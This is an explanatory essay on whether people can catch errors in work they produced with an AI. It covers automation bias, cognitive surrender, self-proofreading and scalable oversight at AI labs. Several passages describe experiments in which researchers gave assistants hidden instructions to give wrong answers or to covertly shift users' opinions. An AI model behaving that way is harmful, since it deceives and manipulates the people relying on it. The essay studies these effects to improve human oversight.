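# Can People Reliably Oversee Work They Produced Together with an AI?

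## What it means to oversee work made together with an AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks an AI system's work and is able and willing to find errors in it and to correct or reject it. In the simplest arrangement, the person checking the work had no part in making it. In much present-day work with large language models, the programs that write prose and code on request, a person and a model write a program, a memo or a research paper together, and then the same person decides whether it is good enough to use. Co-produced work is any output to which both a person and a model contributed content or decisions. A co-producer is the person who made it with the model, and an independent reviewer is a checker who took no part in making it. The question of whether co-producers can find the errors in such work is as much about human psychology as about AI, and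 psychologists were studying parts of it long before language models existed.

### A tutoring study with a mistake in it

Suppose an education researcher wants to know whether an after-school tutoring programme improved pupils' mathematics. The researcher compares the programme's 400 pupils with 400 similar pupils outside it. Each pupil should have one test score from autumn and one from spring. The researcher asks a model for a script to analyse the data, and the first version fills in missing spring scores with statistical estimates. This looks to the researcher like inventing data, so they ask for something simpler. The second version deletes every pupil who lacks either score. The researcher rewrites the part that draws the charts and runs the script. The model then drafts the results section of the report, and the researcher writes the introduction, softens some of the model's sentences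 and moves a paragraph from one section to the other. The report concludes that tutored pupils gained six points more than the rest.

The mistake is deleting the pupils who have no spring score. Tutors gave the spring test at the programme's last session, while the other pupils sat it in class. By then 90 tutored pupils had stopped coming, most of them because they were struggling, so they missed the test. The script removes them but almost nobody from the comparison group. The six points therefore describe the pupils who stuck with tutoring, and the report doesn't mention the missing ones. The researcher reads everything once more, confirms that the numbers in the text match the script's output, and signs off the report.

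The tutoring case is invented, but this kind of error is familiar. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) updated old scientific programs. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results, and the agents could not judge whether the science was right. The tutoring script has this sort of fault because it runs without crashing, but its results address a slightly different question from the one the researcher asked. Blame is also hard to assign, since the researcher wanted simplicity, the model deleted something to achieve it, and the researcher let the deletion stand.

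### Approving, directing and drafting jointly

The researcher could have arrived at the same report with much less involvement, by making one request, reading the result once and accepting it. That is approving, and it is about the least involvement that still counts as co-production. Directing takes more involvement, because the person sets the aim, responds over several rounds, turns down some options and asks for others, while the model writes nearly all of the code and text. In joint drafting, both of them write, and their contributions mix even within sentences, some of which the model began and the person finished. The tutoring script was mostly directed, and the report was jointly drafted.

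*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates tasks in AI research from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. At level 2, the AI assists, and the human mostly drives and reviews everything. At level 3, the AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction while the human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, the AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, and the human supervises, corrects course and approves. On this scale, joint drafting belongs at level 2 or 3, directing somewhere across 3 and 4, and approving at 4. The fit is loose because the scale grades how much of the task the AI does, while checking also depends on where the person's own contributions sit in the finished product.

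Findings about one degree of involvement may not hold for another, because different things can go wrong. Someone who only approves the work has written nothing, so any special difficulty in proofreading one's own words doesn't apply. They can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Someone who directs the work has made choices and spent hours on it, and may judge the result less critically for that reason. In joint drafting, a person who can't remember which sentences came from the model can't give those sentences extra scrutiny. Experiments in which people accept or override a machine's recommendation provide evidence about approving, while those in which writers proofread their own essays provide evidence about sole authorship. Applying either result to the tutoring report requires a further assumption that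 should be tested.

People's feelings about the work do seem to vary with how much they shaped it. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents disowned work when they had only approved the model's suggestions, and kept a sense of ownership when they had led, iterated or rewritten. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. The survey was small (64 people described at least one task), leaned towards heavy AI users from the researchers' own networks, and measured feelings rather than errors.

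One of its results still counts against treating ownership as a sign that someone is competent to check the work. Only 42% said that, without AI, they could definitely have done the task they felt they owned, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Some had owned the vision of a project and left the execution to the model. A person in that position may care a great deal about the work but be unable to tell whether the execution is sound.

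Real projects also move between degrees. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it, which looks like directing or joint drafting. Yet on average they asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after only about a third of requests. In the other two thirds, the scientists may have approved many of the answers on sight, but they may also have checked some elsewhere, and a chat log would look the same in both cases.

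### Detection rate, false alarm rate and accuracy

Two rates measure how well a reviewer checks work. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags as errors. Neither is enough alone, since a reviewer who flags every line of a script has a perfect detection rate but hasn't distinguished the errors from the correct lines.

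Many studies report accuracy, the share of all items that the reviewer judges correctly, which can be very misleading when most items are correct. If ten of a model's 100 statements are wrong, a reviewer who accepts all 100 is 90% accurate but catches none of the errors.

| Reviewer | Errors found (of 10) | Correct items flagged (of 90) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
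| Finds some errors, over-cautious | 6 | 9 | 87% |
| Finds the same errors, more discerning | 6 | 3 | 93% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The person who accepts everything catches no errors, yet their 90% accuracy is higher than that of the over-cautious reviewer, who catches six errors out of ten.

In general, if e is the share of items that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then a reviewer's accuracy is (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of 1 − e. A reviewer beats that only if e·d is larger than (1 − e)·f, which means that d must be more than (1 − e)/e times f. That factor is 9 when one item in ten is wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is. In the second case, a reviewer who finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags only 1% of the correct items is slightly less accurate than someone who accepts everything. So as models improve,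 checking looks less and less worthwhile when judged by accuracy, however harmful the remaining errors might be.

An accuracy score gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, but they are seldom equally bad. In the tutoring study, the researcher spends ten minutes rereading after a false alarm, while the missed deletion could lead a school authority to pay for a programme that does little. Reliable oversight is better understood as a high detection rate, including for the errors that matter most, with a false alarm rate low enough that people keep acting on the flags.

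Keeping the two rates separate also helps show why a reviewer misses errors. A lenient reviewer flags little, so both rates fall, and telling them to be stricter raises both. A reviewer who does not see a certain kind of error will miss it however strict they are, while raising as many false alarms as before. A co-producer could have either problem, and the remedies differ.

To measure a detection rate, someone has to know how many errors there were, and in ordinary work nobody does. Experimenters solve this by planting errors or using questions with known answers. Companies can sometimes estimate a rate from past failures. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that if its model Claude had automatically reviewed every code change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. That is a detection rate for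 one class of serious error, all of which some very good engineers had missed. Without a false alarm rate, it is hard to know how much the tool would have slowed everyone down.

### Two comparisons

The value of a co-producer's checking depends on what it would replace. Comparing it with a check by an independent reviewer who has the same work and the same time isolates how taking part in the making affects a person's ability to check. Comparing it with accepting the model's output unchecked shows whether the co-producer's check adds anything. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. A co-producer might find half as many errors as an outsider and still be well worth having, or do just as well as an outsider on a task where neither helps.

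Accepting the AI's output is a baseline that people without special expertise often fail to match. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people use online research to judge whether sentences from an AI model's answers were factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged the same 1,918 sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6%, and the AI rater 87.7%. Replacing all of the AI rater's verdicts with human ones would therefore have lowered accuracy.

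But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, whereas replacing the AI's verdicts with human ones throughout lowered it. These accuracy figures have the limits described above, and they don't show how well co-producers check their own work, because the reviewers were independent and had written none of the sentences.

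Both comparisons need care when the work is co-produced. By the final check, a co-producer has already caught some errors and has missed each remaining one at least once, while an independent reviewer sees them all for the first time. A low detection rate at sign-off may therefore partly reflect good work earlier on. A fair experiment would plant new errors in the finished draft or count every error caught from the first request onward. The accept-everything baseline also changes. For approved work, it is the model's answer. The tutoring report no longer has a pure model answer, so its baseline has to be the joint draft as it stood before the last reading.

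### For and against the co-producer

The best argument for letting co-producers check their own work is that they know things the document does not contain. The tutoring researcher knows what the study was for, which options came up and why the estimates were dropped. The researcher may also know that tutors gave the spring test at the last session, which makes the script's deletion of incomplete records a serious error. An independent reviewer with only the script and the report would see that deletion as routine. A good reviewer might still ask how many pupils it removed and from which group, but would have to think of the question without knowing the history.

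Three worries count against this. The researcher has put days into the study and may be lenient with it. The researcher has also already looked at the deletion once and found it acceptable, and may well pass over it again for the same reason. A few weeks later, the researcher may not remember whether deleting those pupils was their own considered choice or came from the model. Each worry is plausible, but each is an empirical claim, and the effect could turn out to be small or absent for this kind of work.

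The advantage in knowledge also depends on how closely the person followed the work as it was being made. Some of the people Wei and colleagues surveyed did not understand much of the code they had produced with AI, and felt no responsibility for it. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A co-producer like that has little more context for checking the work than an outsider, and may have the outsider's disadvantages as well as their own.

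### Why the question matters for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, usually helped by AI, judge the work of systems more capable than they are. A person might use an AI critic that points out flaws, or listen to two models argue opposite sides. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean applying ordinary checks to a very large number of outputs. The methods differ a lot, but they rely on human judgement at some point. If the person judging the work built it with the model, their judgement may be more or less reliable than the method assumes.

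At the companies that build the strongest models, people often oversee work they directed an AI to produce. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain, but the amount of code is what matters to a reviewer, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

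Research is going the same way. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" here roughly means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above and that none was fully autonomous. So well over half of the work was at the level where the AI does large chunks and a person makes the decisions. These numbers are rough because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind them, but most of this work appears to be co-produced in a fairly strong sense.

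OpenAI's figures suggest the same mixture of delegation and steering. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents were completing an estimated 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, though researchers had also changed what they delegated. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. It seems unlikely that anyone follows four parallel tasks as closely as one.

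Errors do get through. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Independent human attention is also scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of its agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of them to people. The monitoring looks for dangerous conduct, so a subtly wrong analysis would probably not trigger it. The person best placed to notice an error like the one in the tutoring script is usually the one who helped produce the work.

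## Automation bias when the user is also an author

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is one explanation for why the tutoring researcher kept a script that did the wrong thing. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, traces the idea to aviation.

The bias produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong output, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The tutoring report may contain both. The researcher made an error of commission by keeping the line that deletes incomplete records. The model then drafted a results section that did not mention the 90 pupils who had left. If the researcher assumed from this that nobody was missing, they also made an error of omission. The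 error of commission is probably easier to catch, since the faulty line is visible on the screen.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone checking a good model, because another check seems like a waste of time after the last fifty found nothing.

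People can follow wrong output without being biased, however. Someone who relies on a tool that is right 95% of the time will be wrong 5% of the time, and may still do better than they would alone. To show bias, an experiment needs a comparison, such as how well people do the same task without the machine, or whether they failed to use contrary evidence they had.

### Confirmation bias and cognitive surrender

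Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It would make a wrong answer that agrees with the reader convincing from anyone. Automation bias depends on the source, so the same wrong answer would be less convincing from a stranger. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the source while keeping the answer fixed, or the other way round. They are hard to separate in co-produced work because a model usually builds its draft on what the user asked for. A researcher who hoped that the tutoring had worked would have had both reasons to like the six-point gain.

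In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where a person hands over one task and goes on reasoning with the result. They treat automation bias as a matter of particular errors, and surrender as a broader, general disposition in which deliberate thinking stops.

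Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. (In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, and the correct answer is five.) Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

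In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence by 11.7 points, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People chose when to consult it, presumably more often when they were stuck, and its wrong answers were ones that many people reach unaided. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a cleaner measure because access to the chatbot was assigned at random. Participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, so if it made no difference when unopened, the fall was about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. This is clearly bias in the sense of doing worse than one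 would have done alone.

It is less clear whether this is a separate phenomenon from automation bias. Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers, their confidence and whether they followed the advice, and an older study would have counted following wrong advice as an error of commission. Their best evidence for a distinction comes from the third experiment, in which some participants learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. If people defer only because they think a chatbot is reliable, they should defer less after seeing it fail. They did, but participants given feedback and a financial incentive still followed more than half of the wrong answers. But seven puzzles may be too few to learn from.

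The distinction would matter for oversight if it held up. Better evidence might help a reviewer who weighs the evidence but gives the machine too much credit, but it won't help one who has stopped weighing evidence and so won't look at it. Co-producers don't fit the theory neatly, since many of them think hard about the work. The tutoring researcher deliberated over the charts and the wording, but could still have surrendered on the one step that mattered.

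### Checking values that an AI had extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to ordinary checking. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted for a given year and type of emission, and participants either accepted the value or flagged it as incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

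The experiment varied three things at random. The AI's first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, which tested whether early impressions last. Half had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. Half were told that the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of them contained an error.

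In a 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues, having to supply a correction made people flag less. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences showed no change in accuracy. The detection rate and the false alarm rate both fell, as they do when a reviewer becomes more lenient.

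This may be the most relevant result for co-producers. An outside reviewer can question a passage and leave it to someone else to fix, but a co-producer who finds a fault usually has to fix it. The tutoring researcher would have to trace the missing pupils, rerun the analysis and rewrite the results. If having to type one number discouraged people from flagging errors, the prospect of a week of rework might discourage them more. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect might be weaker because co-producers have more reason than crowdworkers to want the work to be right.

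People's attitudes to AI and automation, surveyed a week before the task, predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong values. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants took the survey, and the study did not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait associated with scepticism may explain the difference. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct values, so they benefited from a task in which four values in seven were wrong. Scepticism would help much less where errors are rare.

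The kind of error made an even larger difference. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of conceptual errors, which they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. On one table, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct value, which took specialist knowledge to recognize as correct. Participants spent no longer on wrong values than on right ones. The deletion in the tutoring script is also a conceptual error, since every number in the report matches the script's output.

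It is hard to say how much of this is automation bias, because every participant saw a suggestion, and people who don't understand the accounting rules would misread some tables without any AI. An experiment on hiring also tested people without suggestions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants choosing between job candidates showed little bias on their own, but followed a simulated AI's severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time.

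In both experiments, the participants were reviewers. They had not asked for the emissions figures, chosen a method for extracting them or written a report based on them. A co-producer might know the accounting rules much better than a crowdworker, but might also be less willing to accept that the figures are wrong.

### Whether payment and early errors make people more careful

Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a meaningful difference in the emissions study. This doesn't show that incentives never help, because the bonus was only £0.75, nine in ten participants were certain not to get it, and more effort can't help someone who doesn't understand the rules.

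Rewards tied to each answer have worked better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for every correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Because the same participants received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

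Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money separately. They asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the last of five experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and paying or charging participants $0.10 per answer raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Participants became somewhat more careful, but most of the harm from the AI's advice remained, and people who never saw any advice generally did better than 14%.

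Participants in the same experiments could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could ask for its advice declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the researchers also asked about confidence, access to the AI raised it from about 30 to about 76 out of 100 among people with no money at stake. "I can't tell" is a useful verdict from a reviewer because it sends the item to somebody who can. A model that always offers an answer may stop reviewers from feeling that they need help.

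The finding about early errors has a partial counterexample. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, and the average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 respectively. So people do value a tool less when it makes errors, at least when they see them. These participants saw each result and then a summary of how often the tool had failed. Those checking emissions values seem to have had only their own judgement, and anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. People working with a model are usually in the same position, and they often miss the errors that would make them more cautious.

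### Editing a draft that a model wrote

Editing a draft is closer to co-production than accepting or rejecting a value. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with relevant expertise to edit a scientific paper's abstract until it was good enough to submit. Some abstracts came from people and others from AI, and only some of the researchers were told which kind they had. A second group of experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing where they came from. Both groups had a financial incentive to take the task seriously.

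Authors who did not know the source edited the AI-written abstracts less than the human-written ones and found them more readable. Authors who knew the source edited both about equally, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less than the first group did. Disclosure had only minor effects on how they treated the AI-written abstracts, so labeling text as AI-written may not make an editor more thorough.

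The lighter editing may also have been reasonable. Reviewers were no less likely to accept abstracts that had started out as AI text, so perhaps there was less to fix. But the experiment measured how much people changed and whether reviewers liked the result, so a fluent abstract that overstated its findings could have received few edits and still been accepted. The participants were also editing somebody else's research, so they didn't know what had been done as a co-producer would.

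*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people who produced work with an AI. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political statements from a pool of 100 on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. For each statement, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version based on either the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

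Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in about 16%, and the rest were ties. Saving effort can't explain the preference, because by then they had already written a paragraph themselves. In just over half the cases where they preferred the AI's text, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

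The three kinds of input correspond roughly to different degrees of involvement. When the model received only a number, the writer had contributed little to the text and was mostly approving it. Writers whose full paragraph was reworked had drafted the text jointly with the model and had a clear original to compare the result with. The editing rate stayed below 30% in every condition, so people did not edit heavily even when they had written the first version.

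More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs, with about ten readers per paragraph, without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. They rated 29 qualities of the text and its author. The main analysis compared the AI paragraphs, including any edits, with those the same writers had written themselves. It excluded cases where writers had preferred their own paragraph, since they presumably would not have used the AI's.

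The differences appeared on all 29 qualities. On 100-point scales, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, and their text 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Writers also seemed more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. When the model had started from the writer's own paragraph, the shift averaged 5 or 6 points across the 100-point scales instead of about 10.

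The writers had approved text containing these changes, but they welcomed only some of them. When the researchers asked how acceptable various effects would be, writers rated appearing clearer at 80.8 out of 100 and having their political opinions seem more extreme at 35.0. They generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions or background that readers would infer.

### Failed oversight or an accepted trade-off

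The writers may have failed as overseers, because they were asked to make a paragraph match their opinion and approved text that strangers took to express a more extreme one. Or they may have known roughly how the paragraph would come across and accepted it because it was also clearer and better informed.

Röttger and colleagues ran a second study, with 669 writers, to test whether messages about AI's effects would change how people edited and chose between paragraphs. Before editing, and again before choosing, some writers had to acknowledge a warning such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others saw a message about the benefits, both kinds of message, or neither. None of the messages reliably changed how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers conclude that the preference is unlikely to be explained by writers not knowing that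 AI might distort their opinions.

That conclusion is fair but limited, because a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate without seeing that a particular paragraph does. The warning didn't identify any exaggerated sentences or include a measurement, so a writer could have believed it completely, reread the text and still thought it sounded fine. The distortion may also be very hard for one person to see. The 4.5-point shift emerges from thousands of paragraphs with about ten readers each, while a writer has one paragraph and already knows what it is supposed to mean. The warnings are therefore evidence against the explanation that writers didn't know AI tends to exaggerate, but writers may still have failed to notice the exaggeration in their own paragraphs.

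A third study supports the idea of a trade-off more directly. The researchers had a model write several versions of each paragraph, then used software trained on the earlier ratings to pick the one closest to how the writer's own text would come across. This cut the exaggeration of political stance by 54.6%. It also cut the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs seemed less confident and less clear than the usual AI ones, and readers generally took confident, clear writers to be more extreme. (Simply instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect.)

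The qualities that writers like and dislike do tend to occur together in the text, but this doesn't show that writers weighed one against the other. They may have liked the toned-down paragraph less without noticing that the usual version made them sound extreme. A better test would show writers how readers had rated their paragraph and then let them edit it again. If they changed it, they had missed how it sounded to readers, and if they left it alone, they had accepted it. On the present evidence, some mixture of the two seems most likely.

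Under either reading, the writers' approval did not stop changes that they said they didn't want. Those changes distorted the impression the paragraphs gave, but they did not have to make any sentence false. The researchers planted no errors, so the study gives no detection rate, and a person who tolerates a firmer tone might still catch a wrong date. An independent reviewer could not have done the writers' job, since only the writer knows what the writer thinks. The stakes were also low, and Röttger and colleagues point out that people may edit more when their reputation or job depends on the text.

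Impression and fact are harder to separate in research writing, because the strength of a claim is part of its content. "Tutoring raised scores by six points" and "pupils who completed the tutoring gained six points more than the comparison group" differ partly in confidence, and only the second is true. The tutoring researcher softened some of the model's sentences, which is more than most of the writers in the study did, but this didn't help because none of the edits concerned who was missing from the data.

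### When writing with a model moves the writer's own opinion

A writer who edits a paragraph until it reflects their opinion assumes that the opinion does not change in the process. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave early evidence that it may change. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

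Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's side as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they held that opinion. The survey result matters more for oversight because writers who have come to agree with a sentence have no reason to remove it, whereas writers who accepted it despite disagreeing might still do so later.

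Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended the work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty or genetically modified organisms, and their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence on them, and The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

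In these experiments, some participants saw similar suggestions as static text rather than getting them from an assistant as they wrote. The interactive assistant influenced participants more, according to the published abstract, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces. Being reminded of the arguments therefore can't explain the whole effect, and writing with the assistant seems to add to it. If the same holds for other kinds of judgement, a co-producer's standards would have shifted more by the final check than those of someone who had only read the same material.

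Warning participants about the bias beforehand didn't reduce the shift here either, nor did explaining it afterwards. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because both methods can protect people against misinformation. Together with Röttger and colleagues' result, these findings suggest that making people aware of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act treats as part of human oversight, may do little by itself.

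These findings have limits. The assistants were deliberately biased, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to see what was possible. An ordinary model may lean less, or in no consistent direction. Changing one's mind in response to a good argument isn't a mistake, and opinions on social media or the death penalty can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments didn't test whether people miss errors. It is an open question whether a model's suggestions could shift someone's view of how to treat missing test scores the way they shift opinions on public issues.

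As a precaution, people could write down their own view before they see any AI text. Röttger and colleagues' writers had first set down a rating, their reasons and a full paragraph, so they had a record of what they thought at the start. Someone who begins with the model's suggestions has no such record. If the tutoring researcher had written a sentence about how to handle pupils who left before asking for any code, the researcher could at least have checked the script's deletion against it. A record is no guarantee, since most of Röttger and colleagues' writers still left the AI's paragraph unedited.

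### Finished products and longer conversations

Most experiments so far have given people a single answer or draft, or a stream of suggestions they didn't ask for. People who direct a model over many rounds might be more critical, and some evidence suggests they at least ask more questions. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A model classified each one for eleven user behaviours, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

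In 85.7% of the conversations, users iterated, building on earlier replies to refine the work instead of accepting the first response. Users were 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the others, and four times as likely to point out missing context. The tutoring script needed this second kind of correction because the model didn't know when the spring test took place.

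Iteration and questioning went together overall. But in the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, users gave more direction and questioned Claude's work less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to iterate, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

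Anthropic suggests that users may question a polished result less because it looks finished, which would fit the abstract-writing experiment, where people edited fluent text only lightly. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Artifacts may include more tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing the look of a web page. Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or sending the draft to a colleague. The chat would not show these checks, or any mistakes that users noticed and fixed by hand. For code, this could be most of the checking.

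The link between iterating and questioning may not be causal. Users chose whether to iterate, so careful people may do more of both, and complex tasks may call for more of both. The two measures also partly overlap, because a user who challenges a reply and gets a better one has also refined the work over several exchanges. Encouraging people to have longer conversations might therefore not make them any more sceptical.

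Even a perfect record of who asked questions would not show how many errors there were or how many the users caught. The tutoring researcher would have scored well on the index for iteration because they rejected the first script and asked for a simpler one, but that request introduced the error.

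## Why people miss errors in their own work

The tutoring researcher read the whole report at least once before signing it off, without catching the error. People can miss a fault in their own work in two ways. One is overfamiliarity, where they know the text so well that they read what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. Someone might type "sprig" for "spring" and read past it four times. The other is leniency, where they see the fault but judge it too kindly because the reasoning is their own. A researcher may reread the line that deletes incomplete records, remember why they wanted it, and move on.

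People can miss errors in their own work because they know the text too well to read it closely, or because they judge it too leniently. Psychologists have mostly studied overfamiliarity using essays and planted typing errors, and leniency using logic puzzles and a conjuring trick. Time away from a text might cure overfamiliarity, but a lenient author could come back fresh, read every word and still approve a mistake.

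### Proofreading a text one knows well

Familiarity with a text can make its errors easier to find. Burgoyne's (2019) dissertation, *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, reviews experiments from the 1980s in which the psychologist B. A. Levy asked people to proofread short passages containing misspellings such as "ahout" for "about". Those who had already read a clean version several times caught about 10% more of the errors than those who had not, and they were faster.

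Levy and colleagues repeated the test with errors that were real words, confusing "sale" with "sail" or "major" with "mayor", because people in the original test might only have been scanning for odd strings of letters. Familiarity helped people find these errors too, which suggests that they were comparing each sentence with the meaning they remembered.

Writers know their own text best, so this evidence suggests they should be excellent at proofreading it. Daneman and Stainton tested this in 1993. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, some proofread their own essay, some proofread a stranger's, and others proofread a stranger's after reading a clean copy of it three times. The experimenters told the students that they had added errors to all the essays, such as "student like" for "student life".

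Burgoyne reports that students found 20% fewer errors in an essay they had just written than others found in a stranger's essay they had already read. Some familiarity helped, since people who had read the stranger's essay beforehand found 7% more errors than people seeing it for the first time. Compared with those first-time readers, students checking their own essay found roughly 13 or 14% fewer errors.

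Daneman and Stainton attributed this to expectation. People who have just written a text can supply most of it from memory, using an occasional word as a cue for the rest, so they look at "like" and read "life". All fluent readers do this to some extent, and Burgoyne cites an estimate that they can skip up to a third of the words in a passage. But authors have much more knowledge of the text to fill the gaps with.

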